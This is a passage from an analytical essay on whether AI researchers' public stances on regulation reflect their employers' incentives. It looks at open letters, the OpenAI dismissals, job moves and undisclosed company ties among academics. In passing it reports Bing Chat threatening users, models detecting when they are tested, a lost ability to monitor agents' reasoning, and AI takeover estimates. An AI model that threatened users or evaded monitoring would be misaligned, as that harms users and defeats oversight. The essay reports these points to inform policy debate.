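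Meta comes closest to a clear case of employees publicly disagreeing with their company. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that on the day Meta's chief scientist signed the statement, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg complained that the discourse of rival labs was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Meta's 62 signers were at odds with his tone, though his remark was about rival labs, not the statement.

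Almost a quarter of the signers stayed anonymous even though most of their employers endorsed the text. Some may have signed before they knew their company would approve, and others may have wanted to avoid abuse online. Some anonymous signers of the 2024 letter may have had similar reasons, so fear of OpenAI's managers may not explain all of the anonymity there.

Signing also committed people to very little. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, had talked to many signers and said they did not want a pause (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Google's Danny Sawyer thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but he signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment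 at OpenAI, went much further than the statement, writing that the world may soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development.

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi supports the statement and defends its ambiguity about the risks because it let people with different beliefs sign. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that AI could wipe out humanity, accused its authors of "softpedaling". If either is right, the number of signatures is weak evidence of support for any binding rule. The signers' personal comments are more informative, but only 70 signers had left one on the first day.

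### How many signed, and what silence means

thezvi also quotes Andrew Trask, who divided the number of signers on the evening of July 28 by the headcounts on LinkedIn.

| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signers | Staff on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

These shares are rough. Epoch AI warns in its *AI companies* database that headcounts for Google's AI division are not directly comparable with OpenAI's, because Google may count many support staff elsewhere. Google's signers also include people from its cloud business, who may not be in Trask's denominator. The share was probably much higher among senior researchers, since thezvi thinks far more than 4% of the biggest names signed. A smaller share of OpenAI's staff signed the SB 1047 statement. It had 15 signers there, a little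 under 1% of the company's staff, which press reports put at about 1,700 in September 2024.

Many of the 97% of OpenAI's staff who didn't sign *Pacing the Frontier* may agree with it, so it would be a mistake to count them all as opponents. If only people who agree with a statement sign it, 3.3% of staff would sign whether half agreed and about one in 15 of those signed, or 90% agreed and about one in 27 of those signed. We therefore can't tell from the list whether the company is divided or nearly unanimous. People who agree may never see the text, dislike open letters, worry about a visa that depends on their job, or think their chief scientist's signature is enough. Some will refuse to sign because they find the request too weak.

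Not signing a staff letter is stronger evidence of disagreement when nearly everyone else signs. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him, according to Transformer. Kokotajlo and Jan Leike, who both left the following spring and criticised the company, were apparently among the few who did not sign. The letter also shows how many people will sign when it suits most of their colleagues, although the staff's shares could also have lost a lot of value if the company had collapsed.

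### When a signature pays

Employees who own shares seem to speak against their own interest when they call for regulation. Federal requirements could reduce profits if they slow the release of new models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public.

But these letters don't necessarily go against the signers' interests, because some rules would favour their own companies. A coordinated slowdown would hold back every developer at once, so it could preserve the leaders' advantage and save them some of the cost of racing. The Next Web reports that critics made this charge against *Pacing the Frontier*, but that nobody has proved such a motive. Similarly, SB 1047, which some Anthropic employees supported, would have required competitors to have the kind of safety plan that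 Anthropic already had.

Shares probably influence what people believe more than whether they sign. A hypothetical employee with $2 million in shares would lose $100,000 if a law reduced their value by 5%. If her signature made the law more likely by one chance in 10,000, signing would cost her $10 on average. If the law instead raised the share price by 5%, she would gain $10 on average from signing. Losing her job, or just her manager's goodwill, would cost her far more. The risk in signing therefore comes mostly from contradicting the employer. The 37 signers at opposing companies did this in 2024, but the OpenAI and Anthropic signers in 2026 did not.

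### Three dismissals at OpenAI

That career risk became the subject of a public dispute when the Wall Street Journal reported on October 1, 2026, that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. One of the newspaper's reporters later identified them as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. According to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*, the Journal reported that OpenAI had accused the researchers of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. A company spokesperson said an investigation had confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

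The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes the accounts the researchers gave a week later. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, the nonprofit evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his repeated warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its AI agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied leaking its intellectual property. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the three wrote in a joint letter to OpenAI's safety committees that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material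 before sharing it.

OpenAI answered on October 9 that the breach of trust went beyond what the letter described, and that it had never fired anyone for raising concerns. It promised to go ahead with its plans for outside safety assessors. It did not explain the breach and said it generally keeps employment matters private. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reprints the statement.

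Representative Greg Casar said it looked as if OpenAI was "firing whistleblowers". Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC (a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), also condemned the company. Both reacted to the first press report, before the researchers had given their account. Guardrails Alliance had an obvious reason to believe the worst of OpenAI, because it was formed to counter a group funded by the company's president, Greg Brockman.

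The public evidence does not show who is right. Both accounts include contact with outside safety organisations, but they differ on whether the researchers broke the rules and whether that was the real reason for their dismissal. Many companies would dismiss staff for a serious leak, but a company could also use one as a pretext to get rid of critics. Wang had signed *Pacing the Frontier* by name, but this probably didn't count against her because OpenAI endorsed it. OpenAI had also dismissed two researchers over alleged leaks in April 2024, as Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported. Both had worked on the team that studied how to control superintelligent AI.

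SB 53 might not have helped the three researchers, since METR is neither a public authority nor part of OpenAI's management. Whether or not the law applied, if the dismissals lead the remaining staff to think that working closely with outsiders can get them fired, they will speak less freely, and their silence after October 2026 will be even weaker evidence of agreement than it was in July.

### Did researchers change OpenAI's policy?

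Some researchers are so hard to replace that they can put pressure on their employer. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026), published the day after the dismissals became public, describes a small group who have pay packages worth up to hundreds of millions of dollars and are free to criticise company strategy online. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives must embrace regulation to keep their best researchers.

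Researchers and other employees told Curi that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with legislators in several states. The company had recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a bill on independent audits in California. Brockman had dropped a plan to give another $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC that some researchers had openly criticised.

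If these employees are right, staff and company views may also match because the company adopts the position of people it badly needs to keep, which is a separate explanation from selection, incentives, inside knowledge and speech constraints.

There is little evidence that employees changed OpenAI's policy positions. Those who claim influence would probably like the credit. A source close to the Trump administration agreed that researchers had "neutered" the company, but was complaining about OpenAI's loss of leadership on policy. OpenAI's spokesperson welcomed internal debate but offered an equally convenient explanation, that the company's positions ultimately depend on what it sees in its own technology. Other sources told Curi that executives had responded to the political backlash against AI, and that companies now try to shape rules they consider inevitable.

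The timing also suggests that OpenAI may have worked with the states for reasons other than pressure from its researchers. On June 2, 2026, eight weeks before *Pacing the Frontier* and more than a month before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI published a blueprint for federal law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the blueprint proposed to write the California, New York and Illinois laws into a federal one and then override the states. OpenAI called this "reverse federalism". Under such a plan, supporting a state bill is a step towards a national rule the company can accept, so it could support the bill without being pushed by researchers. Stan (2026) notes in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* that OpenAI's top strategist promoted this route while its president helped to fund a super PAC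 that wanted to override state laws. Staff could still have argued for the blueprint before June.

Curi (2026) reports in *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* that OpenAI was also enlarging its policy team as efforts to regulate AI grew in both parties. The company would have had to deal with state legislators whatever its researchers thought.

Staff influence is a more plausible explanation for the last-minute support for California's audit bill, since a late decision suggests that something changed the company's mind. That could have been its researchers, the Hugging Face attack or a count of the votes. The link is more direct in Brockman's case, because researchers had objected to the group he then stopped funding. But he didn't take back his first donation of $25 million, and in October the group was still spending millions on at least 48 congressional races, according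 to Reuters. Dated internal messages showing researchers objecting and managers then changing a draft position would be much better evidence than anyone's recollection.

Researchers have pressed their companies on other subjects too. Curi reports that they complicated Anthropic's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter on the military use of AI, and wrote that it was meant to create "shared understanding" among staff who did not know where the others stood (TechRadar, *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*). John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave a similar reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier*. Such letters can help staff act together even if they give outsiders little new evidence about the risks. In September 2026, several Anthropic employees went beyond a joint letter and, while still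 working there, publicly endorsed criticisms made by Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned.

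## Researchers who changed employer

Comparing a researcher's stance before and after a change of employer tests the incentive effect better than comparing two groups, because the person is the same. If the stance doesn't change, that fits selection, where people choose employers that suit their existing views, better than it fits an incentive effect.

The six researchers in the table all changed employer between 2023 and 2026. Most had publicly stated their views on risk before they moved. Those who left over safety concerns mainly became more outspoken about the companies.

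| Person | Move | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Left Google, May 2023 | March 2023: "not inconceivable" that AI wipes out humanity | May 2023: AI development should slow until people understand the risks |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Left OpenAI, 2024; now leads a nonprofit | 2020: a modest advantage could let an AI take over much of the world | August 2024: criticised OpenAI for opposing SB 1047 |
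| Jan Leike | OpenAI to Anthropic, May 2024 | July 2023: superintelligence could cause human extinction | May 2024: OpenAI puts products ahead of safety |
| Yann LeCun | Meta to his own start-up, end of 2025 | October 2023: regulating AI research is counterproductive | January 2026: American developers are wrong to become more closed |
| Jacob Coxon | Left Anthropic, September 2026 | Early 2026: chose Anthropic for its safety work, by his own later account | September 2026: companies should coordinate, perhaps with a temporary ban on better models |
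| Paul Christiano | Joined OpenAI's board, September 2026 | April 2023: 22% chance of an AI takeover | September 2026: people will lose control of superintelligence unless safety methods improve |

### Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google

Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's AI systems, had worked part-time at Google for a decade, according to WHDH's *AI pioneer quits Google to warn about the technology's dangers*. Google had earlier paid US$44 million for the company he founded with two of his students, Startup Daily reported.

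Geoffrey Hinton's view of AI changed before he left Google. In March 2023, he told CBS that general-purpose AI might be 20 years away or less. Until recently he had expected it to take 20 to 50 years. When the interviewer asked whether AI could wipe out humanity, he said it was "not inconceivable" and declined to say more. He announced his departure on May 1.

Geoffrey Hinton said more about AI risks after he left Google. He argued that researchers should slow AI development until they understand the risks better, according to SiliconANGLE's *Deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google, warns of AI risks* (2023). He told the New York Times that he had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies in public until he had quit. This is consistent with his job having mildly limited what he said. He described no threat or contract, and he seems to have held back mostly out of a sense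 of duty to his employer.

Hinton had little bad to say about Google. According to DW, he said he left so that he could discuss AI's dangers without worrying about the effect on the company, which he said had "acted very responsibly". He was correcting the impression, from the New York Times article, that he had left to attack his employer. He told the BBC that his praise for Google would be more credible now that he no longer worked there. That is reasonable, because people expect employees to praise their employer. But a former employee can still feel loyal to old colleagues, and Hinton left Google on friendly terms.

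It is harder to say whether leaving Google changed Hinton's view on regulation. The Millennial Source's *Why did Geoffrey Hinton, aka the “Godfather of AI,” leave Google?* (2023) describes his worry that global rules would be hard to enforce because countries could work on dangerous AI in secret more easily than on nuclear weapons. He supported SB 1047 a year later, but no such bill existed while he was at Google.

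### Yoshua Bengio changes his mind without moving

Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, became much more worried about AI in the same months as Hinton. He was a professor at the University of Montreal and had no job at a frontier developer to leave. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In July he told a US Senate subcommittee that human-level AI could arrive within two decades, and possibly within a few years. In August he wrote that for years he had known the arguments about losing control of AI but had not taken them seriously enough, and that ChatGPT had made him reconsider.

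Improvements in language models were probably the main cause of Hinton's change of view, because he and another expert with a different employer revised their views at about the same time, just after the models had improved sharply. Leaving Google then explains why Hinton could speak more freely. However, the two men have known each other for decades and may have influenced each other, so their shared change of view is weaker evidence than two independent changes would be.

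Bengio also has ties. He co-founded Element AI, which ServiceNow bought in 2020, and in 2025 he founded LawZero, a donor-funded nonprofit that works on safer AI. He founded LawZero two years after he changed his mind, so it can't have caused the change, but it does give him a reason not to change back.

### Yann LeCun leaves Meta

LeCun saw the same models as Hinton and Bengio but did not become more worried. As Meta's chief AI scientist, he signed the European executives' letter in June 2023. That October, he told the Financial Times that regulating AI research and development was counterproductive, and he said companies that warned of AI's dangers were seeking regulatory capture. He opposed SB 1047 in 2024.

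LeCun's stance suited Meta and its open-weight models, but the company's position then began to shift. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. LeCun did not change his view. In November 2025, when Anthropic reported that hackers had used its model for espionage, he replied to a worried senator that people who wanted regulatory capture were manipulating the senator, and that they were using dubious studies to get open models regulated out of existence. Newspapers had already reported that LeCun planned to leave Meta, and he confirmed it days later.

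LeCun's new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, is based in Paris and raised about $1 billion in March 2026. It develops "world models", systems meant to learn how the physical world behaves, which he considers a better route to intelligence than large language models. In interviews in January 2026, he still argued for openness and complained that American developers were closing their research while Chinese ones published theirs.

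LeCun kept the same view on open models when Meta wavered and after he left, which suggests that his employer's incentives don't simply explain it. His record is consistent with selection, since he would naturally have chosen an employer that let him publish. The evidence on regulation is harder to interpret, because he still worked for Meta when he made the November remark.

The move also gave him a new stake in much the same policies as before. A young company benefits from open research it can build on, and from light rules if it expects to train large models itself. His low opinion of language models now helps him attract investors, and it also makes warnings about those models sound exaggerated. A move to an employer that wanted strict rules would better test whether his views depend on his employer. However, rules that burdened only the largest language-model developers might help his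 start-up compete, and this has not led him to support them.

### Two departures from OpenAI in 2024

Jan Leike led OpenAI's work on alignment, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. In a July 2023 post on the company's website, he and Ilya Sutskever announced a new alignment team and wrote that superintelligence could lead to human extinction. OpenAI therefore did not stop him from warning about extinction while he worked there. When he resigned in May 2024, he added criticism of the company, which he said had let safety take a back seat to "shiny products".

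Less than two weeks later he joined Anthropic. His criticism of OpenAI suited Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI for researchers and customers partly on its reputation for safety. He may already have been discussing the job when he wrote the criticism. But his concern about safety would also be a reason to choose Anthropic. In his resignation thread he asked OpenAI to put safety first and did not ask for a law, so the thread is weak evidence about his views on regulation.

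In 2020, two years before he joined OpenAI, Kokotajlo argued that an AI might not need an overwhelming advantage to take over much of the world, and compared it with the small Spanish and Portuguese forces that conquered large territories. He kept this view while he worked at OpenAI and held its shares, and he was ready to lose the shares to stay free to criticise the company. In August 2024 he and another former employee, William Saunders, wrote to Governor Newsom about OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047. They pointed out that Sam Altman had called for regulation but was now opposing an actual bill.

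He now leads an AI safety advocacy organisation, and in September 2026 he told the Associated Press that AI was still advancing faster than companies could control it. He dismissed the companies' calls for caution as a way to "dissipate and redirect" the political will for action. An advocacy group has an interest in public concern remaining high, so his current job could reinforce his view, but it can't explain what he wrote in 2020.

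### Jacob Coxon and his shares

Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He told the Wall Street Journal that he had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic earlier in 2026 because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. He resigned on September 8 in a series of posts on X.

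He left Anthropic after four months. Staff have to stay for six before their shares vest, so he left with none, Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop*. He would have reached six months in early November. Anthropic went public on November 18 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and most of his former colleagues became multimillionaires, according to Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026).

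Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quotes his view that OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's understood them but were "locked in a race to get there first". Coxon considered the safety work at both companies inadequate for the pressure they were under. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon did not call it fake.

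He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but that he expected it to, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. His case against Anthropic therefore rests mostly on a prediction about competition, which outsiders can judge for themselves. He had more of an insider's advantage when he described how models behave, for example that they often detect when someone is testing them.

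The Associated Press described him as calling for a pause, but his requests varied:

- In September he wanted AI companies to coordinate, and suggested that preventing a global race might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026).
- On October 5 he told a New York City Council hearing that the world might need some kind of slowdown at the frontier, as News.at's *KI-Experte erneuert Warnung vor "Auslöschung der Menschheit"* (2026) reports.
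- In November he said that Anthropic should refuse to let AI models build their own successors, and that only political action would slow the companies down. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) carries this interview.

### How Anthropic and its staff answered

Anthropic did not immediately comment, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Later that month, when the Associated Press asked what AI companies stood to gain from their warnings, an Anthropic spokesperson said the company had been calling for regulation for several years.

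Three months before Coxon left, Anthropic had said that developers should consider slowing or pausing frontier development so that researchers could study the effects of self-improving AI, as 6abc's *Anthropic warns that AI could soon escape human control* reported. Dario Amodei had also called for mandatory government vetting of frontier models before release, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). Coxon and Anthropic agreed on a good deal, but they disagreed about whether to keep building while no coordinated slowdown existed.

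Two current Anthropic employees responded to Coxon publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, agreed with him that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone. Hubinger put the chance above 10% within the next decade and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, agreed about the danger but said he was speaking only for himself. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Coxon's claim that many executives soften in public the fears they express in private. That may be true, but Hubinger and Marks show that Anthropic employees could warn of extinction without resigning. Neither called the company irresponsible, and Hubinger said he believed it was trying its best.

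Marks also wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned. Senior staff probably own more shares, so if he is right, a larger stake in the company does not make people play down the danger. But this is only one employee's impression, and some critics think frightening claims raise AI companies' valuations.

Many people also read Hubinger's post as marketing ahead of the share sale, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). That suspicion is much less plausible in the case of Coxon, who, as he told Mills, no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic.

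He still owned shares in OpenAI. A ban on improving models would probably have made them less valuable, so asking for one went against his interest. Damage to Anthropic alone might have helped OpenAI, but he criticised OpenAI's staff at least as harshly. At Stanford University on November 9, he called the shares "blood money" but admitted that he liked money. After people mocked him online, he promised to give the shares' full value to AI safety organisations. He also plans to work for a nonprofit, perhaps in AI safety, so he could end up earning his living in the field he has promised to fund.

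His sacrifice is good evidence that he means what he says, but it doesn't show that AI could slip out of control by the end of 2027, as he fears. That depends on the technology and on how companies handle it.

### Paul Christiano joins OpenAI's board

Most of these moves were away from a frontier developer, but Christiano moved back to one. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, then worked at a nonprofit and for the US government's AI Safety Institute. On September 9, 2026, he joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee. Axios quotes his warning from that week that without more robust alignment, people would permanently lose control of superintelligence and most could die.

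In 2023 he had put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. The two statements aren't exactly comparable, because the later one assumes that alignment doesn't improve, but he clearly had not toned down his warnings to get the seat. OpenAI may well have chosen him because of them. An incentive effect would also take longer than a few days to appear. A better test will be whether, after a year or two on the board, he supports a rule that OpenAI opposes.

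### Who leaves and who speaks

People who resign in public are not a random sample of a company's staff. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, of whom 900 are satisfied with its safety work. In one year, 90 of the satisfied researchers leave for ordinary reasons and say nothing, while 10 of the dissatisfied ones leave and explain why. Every public statement by a departing researcher is then critical, although 90% of the researchers were satisfied. The same 10 resignations could come from a company where 500 researchers were dissatisfied and nearly all stayed. The number of public resignations is therefore little evidence of what the remaining staff think.

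Shares can affect when people speak out as well as whether they do. Mills notes that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, did so after years of work and presumably after their shares had vested. If many people wait to vest before resigning, the public hears their warnings later, even if the money never changed their beliefs.

Researchers who leave also don't speak independently of each other. Kokotajlo told the Associated Press that he had advised Coxon before the resignation. Coxon still made his own decision to leave, but his warning and Kokotajlo's overlap more than those of two people who had never talked.

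Everyone in the table chose to move, and most chose an employer or a cause that suited the views they already held. A better test would follow researchers who did not choose their new employer, for instance because another company bought the one they worked for. If their views on regulation then shifted towards the new owner's position, the shift could not easily be explained by researchers choosing employers they already agreed with.

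## University researchers with company ties, and what they disclose

A professor who also works for a company can sign an article with only the university's name, as Fei-Fei Li did in her article against SB 1047, and readers may never learn about the company. Seven weeks after that article appeared, she and 16 other academics published a statement on AI policy. Critics objected to its argument and to its omission of company ties.

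### The case for a high standard of evidence

*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* came out on September 24, 2024, five days before Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. In it, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) pointed to the debate over the bill as a sign that experts did not agree on which risks mattered, whether they would materialise or who should deal with them. If legislators pursue "highly committal policy", they wrote, the evidence of risk "should meet a high evidentiary standard". They warned that a major law passed without a clear understanding of the risks might do more harm than good.

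The researchers took a position between people who want strong regulation against extreme risks and people who want none. They asked for research on marginal risk, meaning the risk that AI adds beyond existing tools such as search engines. They also wanted more transparency from developers, and a mix of laboratory tests and incident reports to give early warning of dangerous models. They objected that no solid evidence supported the computing thresholds in the EU AI Act and President Biden's executive order on AI.

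Their main proposal was a blueprint that would set out policy responses to possible developments, such as a model gaining a certain capability. People who disagree about whether a capability will appear could still agree on what to do if it does.

The article's weak point is that it never defines "highly committal" or says how much evidence would be enough. A duty to publish a safety plan commits a government to much less than a licensing system does, and readers can't tell from the article where SB 1047 falls between the two.

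### The case against waiting

In their February 2025 reply, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell agree that policy needs evidence, but argue that demanding too much of it before acting makes it harder to collect.

They argue in part that the existing evidence is skewed. Companies choose what to publish. After users received threats from Microsoft's Bing Chat in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Researchers can also measure a model's openly biased answers more easily than its effects on a society. And a good record can be misleading when the danger is a rare disaster. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

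They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In food law, for example, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They argue that a lack of evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban, but is a reason to introduce process rules sooner, because these rules produce evidence. They list 15 process measures, including registration of frontier models, risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the EU had fully adopted nine of them by February 2025, and the United States had adopted one, a government institute for AI safety.

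SB 1047's requirements for safety plans, audits and incident reports were process rules, while its ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk was substantive. This distinction is useful, but it doesn't settle whether to support the bill, because someone could accept everything Casper and colleagues say and still have wanted the reports without the ban.

Casper and colleagues are also too quick to treat process rules as cheap. Registering a model means filling in a form, but an independent risk assessment can cost a lot, and it may produce little useful evidence if the academics who called capability assessment unscientific were right. Casper and colleagues reply that leading developers had already promised to do much of this work. That answers the objection about cost for those developers, but it doesn't show that the assessments would produce useful evidence.

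The two groups agree more than the titles of their articles suggest. Bommasani and colleagues thought transparency requirements would help, and that a registry of capable models might too. The groups differ mostly on whether to legislate before the research is done, and on how much to trust people who say it is unfinished.

Transformer responded to the 2024 article without discussing anyone's ties. It conceded that there was no evidence yet of AI helping amateurs design biological weapons, but objected that a government should not wait for that to happen. It noted that the proposed blueprint resembled "if-then commitments", in which a developer must apply certain safeguards once its model has a certain capability. SB 1047 would have required companies to write such commitments and keep to them. Transformer therefore proposed asking for specific triggers to tell a sincere call for evidence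 from a delaying tactic. Bommasani and colleagues wanted a blueprint with triggers but named none. That seems to me the most serious criticism, and one can make it without knowing who employs them.

### The company roles the article left out

Casper and colleagues also complained that five of the 17 authors had roles at companies that future AI rules might affect, and that the article listed only their academic posts. The table compares their company roles with the academic posts listed, and includes what the authors stated when the journal Science published a revised version in July 2025.

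| Author | Post listed in 2024 | Company role, according to Casper and colleagues | Stated in Science in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fei-Fei Li | Stanford | Co-founder of World Labs | World Labs |
| Percy Liang | Stanford | Co-founder of Together AI | Together AI and three other companies; adviser to two more |
| Ion Stoica | UC Berkeley | Co-founder of Databricks and Anyscale | Executive chairman of both |
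| Joelle Pineau | McGill | Vice president of AI research at Meta | Nothing |
| Gaël Varoquaux | Inria, a French research institute | Co-founder of :probabl | Nothing |

In October 2024 the authors added a note to the original article saying that several of them had unlisted affiliations and that the piece reflected only their personal views. Casper and colleagues replied that this still did not disclose the conflicts of interest, and they are right. A legislator's assistant who read the note would have had to look up 17 people to find out who had a tie and to which company.

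The phrase "conveniently hidden" goes too far, because it suggests that the authors meant to conceal their ties. Anyone could find out that Stoica had co-founded Databricks or that Pineau worked for Meta, and academics often sign with their university alone out of habit. But the omission left readers without that information, whether or not it was deliberate. Meta had opposed SB 1047 a few weeks earlier, so a call for a high standard of evidence from one of its vice presidents carries less weight than the same call from a professor at McGill.

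The ties don't show whether the argument is right, and people without these ties made it too. Casper and colleagues quote Arvind Narayanan, one of the other 12 authors, who had argued in a book he wrote with Sayash Kapoor that nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability of a catastrophe from highly advanced AI.

### What changed in the Science version

Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* summarises the revised version, which had 20 authors. They again appear under their universities, but this time eight report company roles in the acknowledgments. Besides Li, Liang and Stoica, these are Sanjeev Arora (part-time at Meta), Yejin Choi (a consultant to Nvidia), Sanmi Koyejo (co-founder of Virtue AI), Dawn Song (founder of Oasis Labs and also at Virtue AI) and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar (on the board of Inflection AI).

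Casper and colleagues did not count Arora, Choi, Koyejo and Song, who had all signed the 2024 article. The count of five may therefore have been too low, although some of these ties may have started later. Pineau may have no entry because she had left Meta by the time Science published the article. The statement doesn't show whether Varoquaux's role had changed. It also gives no amounts, so readers can't tell a small consulting fee from a shareholding worth millions.

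The authors did not discuss the complaint about disclosure in Science, but they cited Casper and colleagues' paper and moved partway towards its argument. They acknowledged that the tobacco industry had used inconclusive studies to delay regulation. They dropped the demand for a high evidentiary standard and wrote that policymakers should not remain idle while evidence is limited. They also asked governments to make large AI companies publish more about their safety practices, to encourage testing before release and to protect outside researchers from legal threats. Most of these measures would be process rules.

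Casper and colleagues had thanked Bommasani and Song for discussions, so the critics may have persuaded them. Either way, the authors asked for more regulation in the version that disclosed their company ties than in the one that didn't. This is hard to explain if the ties dictated their views, but it is only weak evidence against an incentive effect, because large developers find transparency rules easier to accept than almost any other kind.

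### How common such ties are

The most detailed count of company ties among AI academics is several years old. For *The Grey Hoodie Project*, first circulated in 2020, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) searched the websites and CVs of all 267 tenured and tenure-track research professors in the computer science departments at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. They looked for ties to 14 technology companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI.

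They recorded whether a professor had received a grant or award from one of these companies, whether a company had paid for any of the professor's doctoral or postdoctoral work, and whether the professor had ever worked for one, even as a consultant or an intern. If a website had too little information, they marked the answer as unknown. The table gives their results and the possible range for the whole group, from the share if none of the unknown cases had a tie to the share if all of them did.

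| Professors | Direct company funding, where known | Possible range | Any tie, where known | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science (267) | 77 of 149 (52%) | 29–73% | 125 of 148 (84%) | 47–91% |
| Working on AI (135) | 48 of 83 (58%) | 36–74% | 75 of 85 (88%) | 56–93% |
| At least one AI ethics paper (49) | 19 of 33 (58%) | 39–71% | 32 of 33 (97%) | 65–98% |

The 97% figure sounds the most alarming, but it leaves out 16 of the 49 ethics researchers. The method probably also inflates it, because one line about a Google award is enough to count someone as a "yes", but they count as a "no" only if their CV looks complete. Professors with short websites are therefore usually marked "yes" or "unknown".

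Ethics researchers were no more likely than other AI researchers to have received direct funding. Companies may simply fund AI research in general, and Abdalla and Abdalla included the wider AI group to check for this.

Their broad definition also treats very different ties as equal. A professor who interned at IBM for one summer 15 years ago counts the same as one who runs a company today. Nearly everyone has a tie by this measure, so having one can't explain why researchers disagree about regulation. Geoffrey Hinton, who worked for Google, and Yoshua Bengio, who co-founded Element AI, another company on the list, would both have a tie, and both supported SB 1047.

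Abdalla and Abdalla also searched Nature and Science for opinion pieces on the ethics or social effects of AI and found 17, of which 10 had at least one author with a company tie. They found that all but one of the workshops on ethics or fairness at NeurIPS between 2015 and 2019 had an organiser with a current or recent tie to a large technology company. The exception was a workshop on AI in finance, which featured the heads of AI at four big banks.

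Newer studies have mostly counted things other than company ties and disclosures. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability from five companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. Company researchers increasingly studied how to align and test models before release, and gave less attention to problems such as bias after release. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with a group of high-stakes topics that included misinformation, persuasion and the use of AI in medicine and finance.

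Those figures measure what people study, not their views on regulation. Strauss and colleagues also assigned each author to a single institution, so a professor with a second job at a company appears in their data under only one of the two. This was sensible for comparing research topics, but it means the data can't identify researchers with both jobs, the group at issue here.

### What a sponsorship effect looks like in medicine

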